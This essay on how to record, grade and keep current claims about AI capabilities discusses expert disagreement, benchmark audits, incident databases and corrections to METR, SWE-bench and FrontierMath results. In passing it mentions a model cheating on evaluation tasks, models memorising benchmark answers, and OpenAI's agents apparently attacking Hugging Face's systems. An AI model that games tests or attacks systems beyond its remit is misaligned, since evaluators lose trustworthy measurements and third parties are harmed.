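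The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so its figures don't show what experts in general believe. It also can't separate opinion from background, because nearly all the specialists were on one side. The result is still discouraging for anyone hoping that shared evidence and weeks of polite argument will bring agreement. In the institute's larger 2022 forecasting tournament, which had 169 participants, superforecasters and specialists also ended up far apart on AI.

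Some of that tournament's questions have since come due, so the institute could check who had been right about the near term. In a 2025 follow-up, it reported that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw.

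The UN panel was therefore probably wise not to put a probability on loss of control. If its members' estimates differ as much as those of the 22, a single number would mislead readers, who would learn more from the spread.

### Agreeing on how to test

Experts who can't agree about AI in 2100 may still agree on how to run a test next month, which commits them to taking the result seriously. Medical researchers have shown that this approach works for AI. Liu and colleagues (2020) started with 29 candidate items that a report of a clinical trial of an AI system might have to include. They put these to 103 people in a two-round Delphi survey and then to a meeting of 31, and ended with 14 new items for CONSORT, a standard checklist. For example, authors have to state which version of the AI system they used and describe any analysis of its errors.

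The UN panel's members seem to agree more easily about testing than about the future. They write that evaluators should test the deployed system, including "tools, environment and users", instead of the model alone. They also favour keeping test questions private so that models can't memorise them, testing models by having them carry out tasks, monitoring after release, and giving trusted evaluators deeper access. Sceptics who think benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do and campaigners who think tests miss dangers would both want most of this.

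Experts who agree that evaluators should test the whole system can still disagree about details, such as which harness to use for GPT-6 Astra or whether cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol counts as failure. Those choices greatly changed the results. NIST, the American standards agency, has begun to address such details in AI 800-2, its draft guidance from January 2026 on automated benchmark tests of language models. The guidance covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it and reporting the results. It is voluntary and doesn't cover studies of how people use AI or open-ended attempts to break a system.

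In late 2024 the AI institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore led a joint trial in which governments ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two evaluators who disagree about a model could likewise settle on the tasks, the harness and the scoring, run the test separately, and go through every question on which their results differed.

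## Recording claims and keeping them current

A finding that sceptics and campaigners both accept is of little use to a legislator who cannot find it, or who finds it a year later and cannot tell whether it still holds. A register of verified claims would address both problems by giving each claim one public entry that shows how good the evidence is, when to stop relying on the claim, and what has changed since it was first recorded.

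### What an entry contains

1. Claim. One sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. Scope. The system, version, configuration and tasks, along with the likeliest misreadings.
3. Test date. The day the test ran, which can be a year before the paper came out.
4. Sources. The original documents, with dated copies in case someone edits them.
5. Producers. Who ran the test, and whether they work for the developer.
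6. Grade. The level of confidence, with a reason for each deduction.
7. Interests. Who paid, who gave access, and who could change the text.
8. Dissent. Who disagrees, with which part, and on what grounds.
9. Expiry condition. The event after which nobody should use the claim as a guide to the present.
10. Correction log. Every change, with its date, the old and new values, and the reason.

The interests field needs more than a label such as "third-party". METR (2026) describes its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as independent, but notes at the top of the post that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. The record should show these conditions next to the result.

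### A completed entry

METR has already revised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, once. In February 2026 it estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The news site AIGazine reported the original estimate as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR then found a mistake in its statistical model and corrected the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

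Even the corrected figure depends on very few tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In a technical note from March, METR (2026) calculates that the model's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Almost all the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Training on the answers would produce the same pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

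People also disagree about what the measure is good for. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. METR accepts part of this. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that a two-hour task means two hours for someone new to the project. One of the measure's main authors wrote in a January note from METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

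The entry might look like this, with an illustrative grade:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
| Scope | Self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours or do a professional's job |
| Test date | Not stated; METR added the result on 20 February 2026 |
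| Sources | METR's results page, its March note, and its public code and data |
| Producers | METR (third party) |
| Grade | Low. Starts at high and loses two levels for imprecision, because the interval is so wide |
| Interests | METR takes donations, not fees, but developers give it free access to models |
| Dissent | METR's own alternative analyses mostly give lower figures; Naam thinks such horizons overstate performance in real work |
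| Expiry condition | METR replaces the task suite, or Anthropic changes or withdraws the model |
| Correction log | 3 March 2026: about 14.5 hours became 11 hours 59 minutes, after METR fixed an error in its curve fitting |

The entry met its expiry condition on 20 November, when METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The old entry should stay in the register, marked "expired". It still correctly records how Opus 4.6 did on the old tasks, but it no longer describes the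 best measurement available.

### Tracing a score through five levels

For test scores, Evaluation Cards already does part of a register's work. It is a public database and website from the EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation. Its main idea is that a score needs an address. Someone who reads that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH", a well-known set of competition problems, might think the model solved nearly all of them. Reuel and colleagues trace the number through five levels:

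| Level | What it is | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks that measure the same kind of thing | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of questions with its own scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that set | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The 99.4% therefore refers to the advanced part of a 500-problem selection from MATH, which has 12,500 problems in full. Two people who quote different "MATH" scores for GPT-5 can compare the paths and see where they differ. If a benchmark does not belong to a composite, that level stays empty. The software also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so that the model's results stay in one place.

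The coalition's rules for Evaluation Cards would suit any register. The coalition leaves a gap where a developer published no score, rather than estimating one. It keeps developers' and outsiders' results in separate rows, even when they agree, and gives its corrections version numbers. However, Evaluation Cards does not grade the evidence and covers only tests of models.

### What the audit of public results found

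Reuel and colleagues used the database to audit about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can't compare it with anyone else's. That party is usually not the developer. Developer-only reporting is most common for tests of agents, at about 15%, and is below 1% for safety benchmarks.

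Rerunning the test is rarely possible either. Of 50,461 entries, each pairing a model with a full path to a score, 96.5% lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing are the maximum output length (95.6%) and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are (93.9%). The output limit matters because a low one can cut a model off in the middle of its reasoning. Every entry for a test of agents lacks the plan and the limits that the agent worked under. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same pair, the developers' rows contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' rows contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may be in papers or appendices that the database did not draw on.

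When several organisations measure the same model in the same way, their scores often differ. The audit found 181 groups of such results, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). Reuel and colleagues also found such a difference in only 7.2% of all model–benchmark pairs reported by more than one organisation. The two figures are probably compatible, because organisations can test a model on the same benchmark but report different metrics, which can't be compared. The 51.9% figure better shows how often scores differ when they can be compared, though it comes from a small and unusual sample.

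The audit used the same threshold for every benchmark and made no allowance for chance, so some of these disagreements may be luck. If a model's true success rate was 50% and two evaluators each gave it 100 randomly chosen questions, their scores would differ by more than five percentage points over 40% of the time. With 5,000 questions each, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

### What incident databases add

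Incident databases record what has gone wrong when AI systems are used, which scores don't measure. They are the closest thing to a register for claims about events. The best known, the AI Incident Database, has been public since 2020. It gives each event a number and files all the news reports about it under that number, so a fraud reported in forty articles counts once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically picks out possible incidents from the news, which is faster but lets in more errors.

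These databases are good for showing that a type of harm has occurred and for finding similar cases that nobody had connected. Their editors can also revise an entry as facts come in. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems in July 2026 before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers, so an entry written on the first day would have needed its attribution changed within the week.

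Incident databases are much better evidence that a harm occurs than of how often it occurs. The Stanford AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. AI systems may have become more harmful, but the number of users and journalists' interest also grew. An airline regulator can divide accidents by flights because airlines have to report both. Outsiders don't know how many times AI systems are used, and the count misses harms that never make the news, such as when a patient follows a bad answer and tells no one. A register can therefore cite a database to show that a harm has happened at least 12 times, but not that it happens once in a million uses.

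### How far research lags behind the models

By the time a study appears, the model it tested may no longer be the one people use. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, covers 18,574 papers that tested language models, mostly published between 2022 and April 2026. It compares the best model each paper tested with the best model publicly available on the day of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among the 12,668 papers Gringras and Salahshoor could score, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points.

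Most of the papers do not give a test date. For these, Gringras and Salahshoor followed their registered plan and assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that give a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The best available model was improving by about 12.5 points a year, so 10.45 points is about ten months of progress and 3.52 points is a little over three months. If the larger figure is right, researchers typically chose a model that was already well behind, perhaps because it was cheap or free, and funders could help by paying for better ones. If the smaller figure is right, researchers typically chose a nearly current model that fell behind while they wrote the paper and a journal reviewed it, and more money for access would do little to help.

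The median gap depends heavily on the assumed delay between test and publication. If Gringras and Salahshoor assume a year, the gap falls to 3.83 points. If they assume no delay, it rises to 14.84, which is also roughly the gap a reader faces on publication day. The figure of 3.52 comes from papers that state a test date, and it may not hold for other papers. Only about 28% of the medical papers and 5% of the coding papers state one, and authors who record the date may also choose a model more carefully. A register should record that the typical paper tested a model some way behind the best, and that nobody can determine the exact gap until more authors give the date.

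Two other findings are better supported. The gap grew under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried, by about 4 points a year in the main analysis. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts generalise to "AI", with a fairly narrow 95% confidence interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. An AI model did the labelling, and they corrected its errors against 231 papers they had coded themselves. Using only one coder's judgement gives 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder, so "about half" is a safe summary.

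General conclusions about AI are hard to keep current in a register. The claim that "AI cannot interpret heart traces", for example, names no model, so no new release clearly makes it out of date, and it can circulate for years. Before recording such a claim, the editor has to go back to the original paper and add the model, the date and the settings, if the paper reports them.

An old result may still be correct. The audit measures how far behind the tested models were, but nobody has rerun the 18,574 studies to see which conclusions would change.

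### When to search again

A living review is one that its authors search again and update on a fixed rule as new studies appear. Living reviews became common in medicine during the Covid-19 pandemic, when some teams updated their advice every week. A calendar alone works less well for AI, because three important models may come out in one month and none in the next two. Reviewers could run a regular search every three months, say, and an extra one whenever any of these things happens:

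- A developer releases a model that beats the best one in the review by a margin fixed in advance, such as 8 points on the Epoch index.
- A developer changes or withdraws a model that the review covers.
- An evaluator corrects a test or replaces its tasks.
- A registered study reaches its planned end date.
- Someone credibly reports that a model has done what the review says no model can do.

Gringras and Salahshoor have built a free tool, FrontierLag, that could help with the first of these. A user enters a paper's identifier, and the tool shows how far the tested model lags behind the best one in time and tier. It also shows which settings the paper leaves out.

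Frequent updates make false alarms more likely. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and reviewers recalculate the pooled result after each new batch of data and announce an effect the first time it is significant at the 5% level. With five recalculations, their chance of a false alarm is about 14%. They can avoid this by setting a stricter threshold in advance, or by changing the conclusion only when the new result holds through two updates.

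Different kinds of claim also need different expiry conditions:

| Claim | What ends it |
|---|---|
| "No available model can do this task" | The next strong model, or a better attempt with an old one |
| "This chatbot gives safe medical advice" | Any change to the model, its instructions or its filters |
| "Nurses make fewer errors with this tool" | A new version of the tool, or a change in how nurses use it |
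| "This model completed this task in March" | Nothing, unless the success turns out not to be genuine |
| "Criminals used AI in this fraud" | Nothing, unless better records contradict it |
| "Picking the best of ten equal variants inflates the score" | Nothing, because it is a matter of arithmetic |

Claims that a model can't do something go out of date fastest. For example, a leaderboard result that no frontier model could get past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game held only until OpenAI changed two settings. Claims of success last longer because a model's successor can usually do the same things, though a developer may train the new version to refuse.

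An expired claim may still be true, so its entry should read "not tested on models released since".

### Tracking what depends on a number

Corrections are harder to manage than expiry, because other people will have used the wrong number. Each entry should list the entries that rely on it. When a number changes, the editor leaves the old value visible with its dates, marks every dependent entry "under review", and then recalculates or regrades each one. If a conclusion still holds, the editor should record that in the log too, so the next reader does not have to check again. The editor should also tell the news outlets and database maintainers who repeated the figure.

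Three benchmark corrections from 2026 show why the second step cannot be automatic.

### METR's time horizons

The curve that METR fits to a model's results has this form:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation also included a penalty on β², which made every curve a little too flat. The effect was largest for the strongest models, because there are few long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve.

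A barely visible change in the slope, β, can add hours to a model's 50% time horizon. Suppose, in rounded numbers, that the data show a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 1.2 hours. Its 50% time horizon is then 1.2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is about 12.1 hours if β is 0.60 and about 14.9 hours if β is 0.55.

Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR had kept the results of every run, so it could recalculate all the figures without repeating any tests. Its March note compares the old and new values for every model. But the log on its results page has only one line about the mistake and omits the old values, which someone who had copied "14.5 hours" would need to recognise that the figure was out of date.

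The correction matters most for comparisons between models. METR later estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure. That is 22% below the old figure for Opus 4.6 but 6% below the corrected one, and the intervals are so wide that the two models may well have the same horizon. An editor should remove any comparison that mixes figures from before and after 3 March.

Lowering the latest time horizon by 20% barely changes the trend. METR announced in January that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about 8.2 times in two years. If the earliest value stays the same, the reduction removes about a third of one doubling and lengthens the doubling time to roughly 93 days, which is still rapid growth.

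Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, so a correction can reach it with little effort. News articles such as AIGazine's don't draw on METR's data this way, so somebody has to write to the publisher to get them corrected.

METR's March note also lists remaining problems. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve would be steeper and its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, even though the model would have done better. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people may also have inflated the 12-hour estimate, and the true horizon could be 25 to 40% lower, though METR is very unsure of this. These points belong in the entry's dissent field until METR decides whether to change its method.

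### OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench marks a model's bug fixes by running each software project's own tests on them. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI threw out more than two-thirds of them, largely because of vague instructions and unfair tests, and helped publish a set of 500 that passed the check, SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that set as well. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September.

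The 59% figure applies to the 138 problems audited, not to all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The audit picked problems on which models did badly, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. It confirmed faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 362 problems it did not examine might have faults too.

In this case, no new number can replace the old one. A score of 80.8% remains a correct record of how many problems a model passed, but it is poor evidence of how well the model programs. An unfair test lowers the score of a model that solves the problem in its own way, while a model that remembers the original solution can pass. Editors should therefore lower the grade of conclusions based on these scores, and lower it more when the difference between scores is small. A two-point lead near the top of the table no longer supports any claim about which model is better. The rise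 from 33% for GPT-4o in August 2024 to around 80% is far too large for the 82 faulty problems to explain, although memorised solutions may account for some of it.

Gringras and Salahshoor's illustration of poor elicitation is one of the dependent entries because it starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified. They published this version seven months after OpenAI's second audit, but the editor can keep the entry with a note about the benchmark, since it is only an illustration.

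OpenAI competes with the companies whose models lead such tables, which is a reason to check its findings before regrading anything. The problems and their tests are public, so an independent programmer can check the findings.

### Epoch's corrected FrontierMath

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Scores on the old and new sets are not comparable, because a model can gain points without getting any better. For example, a model that solves 60% of problems will score about 48% if one in five answers in the answer key is wrong, and 60% after someone corrects the key.

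If Epoch has kept a model's answers, it can regrade them where only the answer key was wrong. Where the question itself was faulty, the model has to answer the corrected version, and some older models may no longer be available. In that case, an editor should show a break in the series, as statistical agencies do when they change how they count the unemployed, rather than draw a line across it.

At least two conclusions need rechecking. The UN's scientific panel reported in July that the top FrontierMath score had risen from 19% to 88%. If the 19% came from the old set and the 88% from the new one, the correction accounts for part of the rise, though probably a small part because the rise is so large. The register should record which set each score came from.

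The other conclusion is less secure. In Epoch's January comparison, GPT-5.2 Pro did worse on the hard problems that OpenAI had seen than on those held back, which was evidence against OpenAI having trained on them. If most of the faulty problems were among those OpenAI had seen, the low score there may reflect wrong answer keys, and that evidence would be weaker. Epoch could settle this by repeating the comparison with the corrected problems. Until it does, the entry should stay under review.
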